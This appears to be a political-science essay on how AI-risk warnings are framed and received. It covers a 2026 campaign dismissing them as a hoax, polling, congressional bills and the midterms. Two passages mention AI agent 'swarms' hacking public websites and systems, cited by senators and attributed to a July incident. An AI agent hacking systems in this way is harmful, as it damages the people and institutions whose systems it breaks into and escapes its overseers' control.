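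A good frame doesn't necessarily protect people from messages that deny the problem. McCright and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames in the Face of a Climate Change Denial Counter-Frame*. Nearly 1,600 American adults read made-up news articles that presented action on climate change as an economic opportunity, a matter of national security, a Christian duty or a benefit to public health. Some articles also included a message denying climate change.

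The four positive frames had little or no effect on beliefs about climate change. The denial message lowered trust in climate science, support for cutting emissions and belief that climate change is real, with the largest effects among conservatives. These results suggest that a national security frame is unlikely to win over Republicans by itself. The difference between the positive and denial messages may be partly due to familiarity, though, since most Americans had heard many appeals for climate action by 2016 and one more was unlikely to change their minds.

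Warning people about an attack before they hear it appears to work better. Van der Linden and colleagues (2017), in *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change*, asked 2,167 Americans to estimate what percentage of climate scientists agree that people are causing climate change. Telling participants that the figure is 97% raised their estimates by about 20 percentage points. Showing them a misleading petition, supposedly signed by thousands of dissenting scientists, lowered estimates by about nine points. When participants saw both, the gain disappeared.

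Other participants also received a warning. A general warning that some groups try to mislead the public preserved about 6.5 points of the gain. A more detailed warning, which explained what was wrong with the petition (its signatories included a Spice Girl), preserved about 13 points, or two-thirds of the gain. An AI safety advocate could likewise tell an audience, "You will hear that companies invented this to sell their products", and then give the evidence against that claim. But the experiment dealt with a factual claim that readers could check, and it is harder to inoculate people against the suggestion that a speaker is strange or disloyal.

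In *The Effect of Ad Hominem Attacks on the Evaluation of Claims Promoted by Scientists* (2018), Barnes and colleagues had 439 students and 199 other adults read scientific claims, each followed by criticism of the research, of the scientist or of both. Accusing the scientist of misconduct or a conflict of interest could reduce belief in the claim as much as criticising its empirical basis did. Opponents may therefore be able to discredit a warning about AI by attacking the person who gives it, without disputing the evidence.

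### The campaign of September 2026

Opponents of a warning can dispute the evidence for it, question the speaker's motive, mock the kind of person who gives such warnings (an attack on identity), or accuse the speaker of working against the country or its leader (an attack on loyalty). In the September 2026 campaign against AI "doomerism", opponents attacked motive, identity and loyalty far more than they disputed the evidence.

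In the second week of September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his public statement that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". This is the same argument as the one about second-hand smoke, since the companies' gamble endangers people who never agreed to it. Colleagues at both companies responded in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

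On Thursday 10 September, reporters asked President Trump whether he had any concerns about extinction. "No, I don't have any," he said. He was worried about losing the AI race to China, and thought the United States was about a year ahead. He was disagreeing about priorities without accusing anyone.

Others had already begun to question the motives behind the warnings. *Real Threat or PR Stunt?* (Stauffer, 2026), published that day on the conservative site Legal Insurrection, linked them to a push for new regulations. On 11 September, *The Birth of a Panic* (Thorne, 2026) described an "orchestrated launch". The same week, David Sacks and his co-hosts on the *All-In* podcast suggested that the alarm was a coordinated "psyop" (psychological operation) tied to the midterm elections and to competition from open-source AI. Sacks had also talked of a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that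 included former Biden officials.

Trump took up the theme on Monday 14 September in a series of posts, which *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes as a sharp escalation. He called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He then phoned Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference run by the *All-In* podcast, and told the audience over speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over".

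When Trump called the warnings a hoax, he listed them alongside the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments. His supporters would therefore have understood "hoax" mainly as a claim about loyalty, that the same enemies were trying to bring him down again, even though the word sounds like a claim about evidence. His remark about robots was at least a prediction about AI, though Basu reports no argument for it.

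Conservative writers suggested several incompatible motives that day. Strom (2026) proposed in *The 'Anti-AI' Panic Is Led by...AI Companies* that companies wanted to limit competition and secure bailouts. Dragu (2026) asked in *Is the AI Doomer Wave a Genuine Alarm* whether the warnings were an excuse for global control. Trump wondered why chief executives would want rules that could cripple their own companies. That is a fair question, but it is hard to reconcile with the theory that they expected to profit from the rules.

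On 15 September, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel made a more careful attack in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026). He accepted that Coxon's fear "seems heartfelt" but argued that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" who had belonged to an organised ideological group before he joined either company. This is an attack on identity, but Coxon's earlier views are relevant to how outsiders interpret his resignation. A researcher who becomes terrified while working at a laboratory may have learned something there, so his resignation gives outsiders more evidence about what the laboratory is doing than if he had arrived terrified. Coxon's earlier views don't show that he is wrong, however, and Goertzel also reports that he left two months before his shares vested, a financial loss that makes a publicity motive less likely.

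Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks had gone further by 16 September, suggesting that the resignation itself had been "orchestrated".

The following week, the memo on effective altruism began circulating in the White House. A Trump political adviser from outside the White House wrote it, and Curi and Caputo obtained a copy. The adviser blamed the movement for having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and complained that effective altruists put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The mention of shrimp refers to effective altruists' interest in animal welfare. The adviser called Dario Amodei's family and professional ties to the movement "The Anthropic knot".

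The memo attacked Amodei's identity and loyalty. It listed abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds" without directly connecting any of them to him, and mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, the effective altruist donor who went to prison for fraud. A source close to the administration told Curi and Caputo that Amodei embodied a "globalist approach" contrary to Trump's "America First agenda".

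The adviser had drafted the memo with Trump in mind, so polls are not the best measure of its success. Personal impressions can matter a great deal inside a government. Months earlier, when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, White House officials advised against it because, in one official's words, "Dario's a little too weird". Amodei could probably have answered Trump's questions about AI, but he didn't get the chance.

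### How advocates and dissenting Republicans replied

Coxon anticipated the attack on his motives and wrote that his resignation was "not a marketing stunt". Van der Linden's experiment suggests that a detailed warning protects an audience better than a bare denial. Scott Alexander pointed out in his reply that Amodei was debating superintelligence years before Anthropic existed. That was closer to a detailed answer because it gave readers a date they could check.

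The researchers who publicly backed Coxon made it harder to dismiss him as one eccentric employee. But several people giving the same warning in the same week also looked like coordination to suspicious readers. Advocates can't entirely avoid this problem, since any effective movement coordinates. They can be open about coordinating, as the freeze campaign was, and point out that an organised group can be right.

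Anthropic distanced itself from effective altruism, and Amodei also publicised AI's benefits. In these replies, they did not dispute the assumption that ties to effective altruists would discredit a warning.

Republicans were better placed to answer the accusation of disloyalty. Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026) relays a report that more than a dozen Republican lawmakers had told the news network MS NOW that they took the risks seriously. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a Trump ally, was also campaigning against the president's hands-off approach, according to Raw Story's *MAGA senator creating a mess for Trump over president's newest obsession* (2026). Raw Story's *Existential threat divides White House* (2026) describes an administration divided over whether to rein in AI. It is hard to present a warning as a Democratic plot when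 Trump's own allies repeat it. Like the flight attendants who had helped the case for smoke-free air, these Republicans helped the case for AI safety because the hostile description didn't fit them.

Some advocates had prepared for such attacks. In July, Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, had announced a $15 million project to build support among conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*). A conservative ally recruited before an attack can answer it immediately. But a project with a published budget also invites accusations of astroturfing.

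Other Republicans accepted the attack on motive. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) describes members of Congress who seemed to trust AI while distrusting the biggest AI companies so much that they dismissed the companies' warnings as a money grab. Their constituents may sympathise, since 74% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll in late September that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

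That distrust makes the lesson from tobacco harder to apply. Anti-smoking campaigners could expose executives who denied a danger, and public suspicion of the industry helped them. In September 2026 some of the most prominent people warning about AI were executives, so the same suspicion could make the warning less credible. Advocates can still direct that suspicion at the companies' conduct by asking why firms that describe such a danger keep building AI. Coxon, who accused his former employer, could do this more easily than Amodei.

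### Did opinion change, or only divide by party?

If the campaign persuaded Americans in general, concern about AI should have fallen. If it only sorted them by party, Republicans should have become less concerned and Democrats perhaps more so, with little change overall. YouGov's *Plus polling on AI, military spending, nuclear energy, and nuclear weapons* found that in late July, 56% of Republicans and 68% of Democrats thought AI was advancing too quickly. If those figures had then moved to 46% and 78%, for example, the gap between the parties would have grown from 12 points to 32, but the national figure would barely have changed.

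Concern doesn't seem to have fallen. In July, 63% of all Americans told YouGov that AI was advancing too quickly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% said it was developing too fast in a September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre at the University of Chicago. The two polls used different wording and methods, so the match is partly luck, but they would have shown a collapse in concern.

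The Quinnipiac University Poll asked the same question in March and September. The share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives changed little, and was 53% in September. But the July hacking and Coxon's resignation could have raised that share during those six months, and Trump's posts could have lowered it again.

Opinion did move in Trump's direction in one poll. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that 46% of Americans viewed AI favourably and 45% unfavourably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, chance alone would usually produce a change of less than about four and a half points, so the six-point fall in unfavourable views is probably real. But people can like AI more without fearing it less. For example, someone who has found a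 chatbot useful at work might rate AI more favourably and still worry about superintelligence.

Republicans were less worried than Democrats after the campaign began. Between 18 and 21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI "very serious", according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). In July, a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey (2026) had found almost no difference, with 84.2% of Republicans and 85.2% of Democrats considering AI at least somewhat risky for society.

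The questions are too different to show that Trump split the parties within two months. The Wisconsin figure includes everyone who thought AI was even somewhat risky, so it could have hidden an existing gap in which Democrats were much more likely than Republicans to choose the strongest answer. YouGov's own July poll also had a 12-point gap. By 15 September, YouGov had put online a comparison of liberals and conservatives in which concern about the end of humanity had risen only among liberals since 2023. Most or all of that change therefore probably came before Trump's posts.

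Many Republicans did not immediately follow Trump on AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters on 15 and 16 September, asked whether they prioritised safety or innovation. Trump had ridiculed the idea that AI needed guardrails the day before the survey began, yet 73% of Republicans chose safety and 18% innovation, close to the 80% and 10% among Democrats. "Safety" is an easy word to agree with, though, and some of those Republicans may have had scams or chatbots in mind.

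Trump may have had more success with his argument about China than with the word "hoax". *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll from the same week in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But respondents were split on whether to accept falling behind other countries to reduce that risk, and Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead. Proving that the danger is real would not change these voters' position. A mutual halt like Forsberg's would address their worry about falling behind more directly.

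Judging by these polls, the campaign probably did not persuade the country that the danger was a hoax. It may have widened an existing gap between the parties, but nobody seems to have published results by party from the same question asked at different times, which would show by how much. YouGov could do so by asking its July question again.

Many Republicans were also undecided. In *Trump and AI*, 77% of them approved of Trump's job performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy and 42% weren't sure. If Chong and Druckman are right about repetition, those undecided Republicans will be harder to persuade after a year of hearing "hoax" than they were in the first week.

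## What makes policymakers act on AI risk?

Congress can ignore an issue for years even when most voters want action. Officials who do respond to a warning sometimes only repeat it. For example, in May 1983 the House passed a nuclear freeze resolution, then voted later that month to release money for a new nuclear missile.

An official can take up a movement's ideas at four levels, by using its words, accepting its diagnosis, backing one of its proposals or passing a law. Passing a law can lose a politician donors, allies and the next election, whereas giving a speech carries almost no political risk.

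Officials don't always move through these levels in order. A senator who has never worried about extinction may vote to test AI models because he fears hackers. The British government dropped "safety" from the name of its AI institute but kept its assessment of the risks.

### Surveys and briefings

The most useful survey of officials is already out of date. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports responses from 524 elected officials from American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022, and from 504 a year later. The share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. It rose from 75% to 84% among Democrats and from 43% to 68% among Republicans, halving the gap between the parties.

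These officials backed a proposal, though a very general one. ChatGPT and the open letter of March 2023 both came out between the two surveys, so either could have contributed. Hatz and colleagues point to ChatGPT but can't rule out other causes. Many of the harms officials expected fall well short of extinction. For example, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance and 69% expected more misinformation.

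Republicans and Democrats had similar expectations of AI, but Democrats were more supportive of policies to deal with it. An advocate who convinces a Republican official that AI is dangerous may therefore still have to convince them that a regulator would help, and describing the danger in better words won't do that.

The survey also found that 52% of officials felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, while 30% felt adequately informed. ControlAI has tried to fill this kind of gap in Britain by telling lawmakers plainly that superintelligence could cause extinction. Leticia García, who gave many of the briefings, had met more than 70 parliamentarians by May 2025 and thought few of them were up to date on AI. The more than 110 who have now backed the campaign accept the warning and, in general terms, the proposal that Britain should have binding rules for the most powerful systems,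 though signing a statement is much easier than voting against one's own party.

ControlAI is also judging its own work. It chooses which lawmakers to approach and has an incentive to credit its bluntness for the results. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting about extinction are probably more receptive than those who never reply. And if most lawmakers know little about AI, the first group to explain it clearly might persuade them whichever danger it starts with. Still, the campaign shows that some politicians are willing to put their names next to the word "extinction".

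Few experiments on AI advocacy have used real legislators. In one, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,000 American state legislators about AI policy. Some emails told a story and others offered expert information. Legislators engaged with the stories about as much as with the expert information, even though the subject was technical. But the researchers measured engagement with the emails, and a legislator can click on a link without reaching even the lowest level of uptake.

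### Congress after the September warnings

Jacob Coxon posted a warning about Anthropic and OpenAI on 8 September 2026. Within three days, dozens of members of Congress had called for urgent action, as Solender reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (2026). Most were Democrats, but the Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special congressional session on AI.

Members were soon promoting specific proposals, which Solender and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) describe:

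| Proposal | Sponsors | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Risk evaluation bill | Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | The Energy Department would test advanced AI for dangers that include loss of control |
| Frontier Act | Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Large developers would publish safety frameworks; federal law would override state laws on AI development for three years |
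| Kill switch bill | Representatives Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Powerful models would need an off switch, and the Department of Homeland Security could order shutdowns |
| Superintelligence ban (announced) | Senator Bernie Sanders (independent) and Representative Greg Casar (Democrat) | Advanced AI would pause, and nobody could build superintelligence |

Only the last of these contains what Soares and PauseAI want. Several of the others had already been proposed. Hawley and Blumenthal, for instance, introduced their bill in 2025. The political scientist John Kingdon called such moments policy windows, when a problem suddenly seems urgent and people with a ready solution can get a hearing. On this theory, advocates gain more from an alarming week if somebody has already drafted a bill.

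Hawley and Blumenthal based their case on hacking by AI agents, not on extinction. In a letter to congressional leaders quoted in Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, they wrote that "rogue AI agent swarms" had hacked into public websites and systems, which they thought had removed any doubt that such agents could wreak havoc. Officials trying to persuade other officials apparently prefer past events to forecasts, much as the conservatives in Engagious's focus groups did.

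None of these bills passed that month. The bill that came closest to a vote was a separate kill switch proposal, Republican senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act (Anadolu Agency, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). It would have left the companies in control of the switch. Kennedy told Everett and Gold, for *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (2026), that a broader AI bill "would be impossible" before the midterm elections. On 16 September he asked the Senate to approve his own bill by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. *John Kennedy's AI ‘kill switch’ bill killed by Rand Paul* (Touchberry, 2026) reports that Paul, also a Republican, blocked it.

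Negotiations over a larger Senate bill went no better. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators from both parties might introduce one the following week. By the end of the month the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, wrote that it was unclear whether a bill would be introduced before the election.

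Republican leaders gave different reasons for holding back. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that the industry's fears about AI wiping out humanity were overstated. He also said that with a moratorium "we will lose our edge to China", an objection that would apply even if the fears were correct. Senator Thom Tillis disagreed with Trump that the danger was a hoax but wanted the industry to regulate itself first. Like many Republicans in the local surveys, he was more willing to accept that there was a problem than to have the government solve it.

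Some Democrats also doubted the warnings. The most senior Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. Soares's critics would expect this reaction. Yet the warning still helped win the lawmaker's support for a special committee on AI, which the lawmaker favored because it would save their own staff from having to learn the subject.

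### The Trump administration

The administration was divided as well. Raw Story, citing The Atlantic, reported that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, were open to regulation in September. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted the government to stay out of the way. Trump, meanwhile, had rejected the movement's words, diagnosis and proposals together.

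The administration was stricter in practice than its president's posts suggested. In early December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also said that a Democratic senator's plan to require government approval before a model's release would, in effect, formalize what the administration was already doing.

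This is a surprising amount of action by a government whose leader calls the danger a hoax. Advocates had asked for outside audits for years, but the models' growing abilities are a more likely reason for the action than anyone's wording, as they were when officials held back releases in the summer. Officials can worry that a model could break into government networks without having read advocates such as Yudkowsky.

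Executive action is less secure than a law, though. Trump could cancel the audits at any time, and outsiders can't easily check an arrangement that exists mainly in conversations between officials and companies.

### What the midterms showed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Groups with strong views about AI had spent heavily on the election, mostly through super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, finds that groups that wanted stricter rules outspent the industry's allies, $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

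The industry's main network, Leading the Future, took money from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. All three Republicans it backed heavily in competitive races lost. Public First favours regulation, and its nonprofit arm had received $40 million from Anthropic. It called the overall result "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", as Stan reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

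Public First's own results suggest that party explains its wins better than voters' support for AI safety does. All four of the Democrats it supported on Gage's list won, while four of the five Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th district, it backed the Republican, Scott Singer, who lost to Jared Moskowitz, the Democrat backed by the industry's network. If voters had been choosing between safety and the industry, Public First's Republicans should have done about as well as its Democrats.

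Two other groups, which try to make AI money a political liability, campaigned against candidates. Gage records that all 11 of their targets lost. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio is on both groups' lists, so the groups targeted ten different people. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats. The tenth was Jimmy Gomez, a Democrat from Los Angeles. A national swing to the Democrats can't explain his defeat, but he could have lost for many other reasons.

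Polls gave very different pictures of how much voters cared about AI, depending on how the question was asked. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than one in 200 voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue in a New York Times/Siena poll shortly before the election. In NBC's exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The Times/Siena poll had voters choose one issue without suggesting any, while NBC's named the subject and let them count it alongside other concerns. A politician who saw only the exit poll would badly overestimate how many votes AI safety could win.

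Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that AI did not seem to decide people's votes except in certain local contests. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* partly credited the Democrats' victory to anxiety about AI and technology. Both could be right, because someone who votes against the party in power over electricity bills may be thinking of a data centre and still answer "the economy" in a poll.

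The campaigns mostly talked about harms of this kind. Hashim and colleagues found that in almost half of the key House races, the Democrats' campaign committee advised allies to mention AI and data centres, often by attacking Republicans over tax breaks for developers. An advertisement in Montana featured Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, warning that AI might cause human extinction, but Hashim and colleagues singled it out as unusual. Campaigners had evidently reached much the same conclusion as Trippenbach and colleagues.

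Data centres were also the only AI issue on which voters made law directly, and voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. These restrictions might slow AI a little by making computing power scarcer. But developers can build elsewhere, and refusing a data centre doesn't mean a town has accepted the argument about extinction.

### Stronger bills in December

A month after the election, the proposals in Congress were tougher. Hashim and colleagues describe three: Trahan's revised Frontier Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act, whose sponsors include the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate advanced models and block dangerous ones, and each would leave stronger state laws in place. The bills come close to what a coalition of safety and consumer groups had asked senators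 for in September: binding standards, independent evaluations and freedom for states to go further.

The Frontier Act is especially informative because its content changed after September while its name and leading Democrat stayed the same. The September version mainly required companies to publish their own safety plans, and it would have suspended state laws for three years. Trahan was defending that version soon after Coxon's warning, and she announced the stronger one nearly three months after the warning. The election explains the change better than any shift in how advocates described the danger.

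The day after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes that most legislation needs. He expected a strong AI bill to pass in early 2027, though it would need Trump's signature to become law. The law firm WilmerHale expected AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas.

Democrats may not agree on a bill even among themselves. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) describes four groups: progressives who want moratoriums, business-friendly members who prefer pacing AI to banning it, members who want to start with disclosure rules like those in California and New York, and those who have adopted the safety lobby's demands for audits. A party insider called them "various tribes warring in the dark". Pacing appears here as a moderate position, which is at least a modest success for the word.

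Irwin and colleagues also think the party will need AI policies whose effects voters notice in their daily lives, which would favour action on data centres or harm to children. Voters who elected Democrats because of electricity bills have made it easier to pass a law on dangerous models, but they have no particular reason to reward anyone for passing it.

### Framing against the other explanations

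Incidents probably moved officials. Hawley and Blumenthal cited the hacking directly. Solender notes that cross-party laws tend to follow crises, and gives as examples the infrastructure, semiconductor and gun safety laws that Congress passed after the Capitol riot and the pandemic. The gun law is the most convincing example because it passed within weeks of a school massacre in Uvalde, Texas, while the link between the riot and the infrastructure law is less clear.

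The timing of the new proposals is weak evidence that the language Coxon and his colleagues used prompted them. OpenAI revealed the hacking in July, and the rush of proposals came only after the group spoke out. But Congress usually leaves Washington in August, so September was the first chance many members had to respond to either event. The warning also came from people inside the companies, one of whom had given up his shares, which made it harder to ignore than the same words from a campaigner.

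Public opinion explains less of policymakers' action than one might expect, because the public favoured safety well before Congress acted. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents compared pairs of made-up proposals for regulating AI. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to either government or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to estimate how much each affected people's choices.

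Putting safety first made people 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal, about four times the effect of either of the other two features. Americans shared this preference for safety, and they wanted government rather than companies in charge. They had no clear preference between national and international rules, which is less helpful to advocates of a superintelligence treaty. Left-wing and right-wing respondents had similar preferences.

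The proposals dealt with AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so the results don't show how people would choose if the danger were extinction. But they suggest that voters would tolerate much more regulation than they were getting. American policy at the time leaned towards innovation and let the market lead, but American respondents wanted something closer to the opposite. Politicians could ignore this gap because so few people vote on AI.

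Money may influence politicians mainly through fear. Hashim expects members of Congress to worry less about the industry's super PACs now that those groups have lost prominent races. That only requires politicians to believe the groups lost because of AI, whether or not they did, so Public First has a reason to describe the result as a crushing blow.

Concern about competition with China has mostly kept Republicans from acting on AI risk, and describing the danger in more frightening terms doesn't address that concern. Someone who thinks China will build superintelligence regardless of what the US does may become more eager for the US to build it first. A mutual halt like the one Forsberg proposed might meet Johnson's objection, if he believed China would keep to it.

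Party control seems to have mattered most in 2026. Most of the members who called for action in September were Democrats, and Republican leaders decided which bills reached the floor. Several Democrats were already saying they would deal with AI if they won. The warnings gave them something to say and a reason to act sooner, but Coxon had no power to schedule a vote.

All of this concerns one country over a few months, when incidents, resignations and an election came in quick succession. Framing may have had an effect that these larger events hid. It could also matter more at the lower levels of uptake, where an official is only deciding what to say or whether to take a meeting.

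### How to isolate the effect of wording

A fair test would vary only the wording. A campaign group could request meetings with many legislators and randomly assign each office to one of two briefings. The same person would give both briefings, which would be equally long and end with a request to support the same bill, such as one requiring independent tests of advanced models. One briefing would begin with extinction and the other with harm to children, or with hacking. The presenter would answer truthfully if a legislator asked about the other dangers.

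Researchers could then record what happened at each level by counting who repeated the group's terms in speeches, asking legislators in a short survey how serious they thought the danger was, and treating co-sponsorship of the bill as backing a proposal. They should count everyone they invited, including those who refused to meet, because a topic that impresses the legislators who attend is of little use if it leads most of those invited to decline.

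Congress is too small for this. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of legislators who co-sponsor the bill after each briefing, the number needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference is roughly

n = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Suppose two briefings on a bill differ in wording, and 10% of legislators co-sponsor it after the less effective one. An experiment that split all 535 members of Congress into two groups of about 267 could detect a rise to about 19%, but it would be extraordinary for wording to nearly double support. Splitting the roughly 7,400 US state legislators into two groups of 3,700 could reveal a rise to about 12%.

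No group could brief that many people in person, so the test would probably have to use video calls or short written briefings, which may persuade less. A legislator briefed on extinction might also talk to a colleague in the same chamber who was briefed on children. Giving every legislator in a state the same briefing would prevent most of this, but it would leave only 50 states to compare, and a single state's politics could distort the result.

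Laws would be even harder to study, because a legislature may vote on such a bill once or not at all. The closest substitute is to track similar bills in states controlled by the same party and see whether they got further when their sponsors talked about extinction than when they talked about children.
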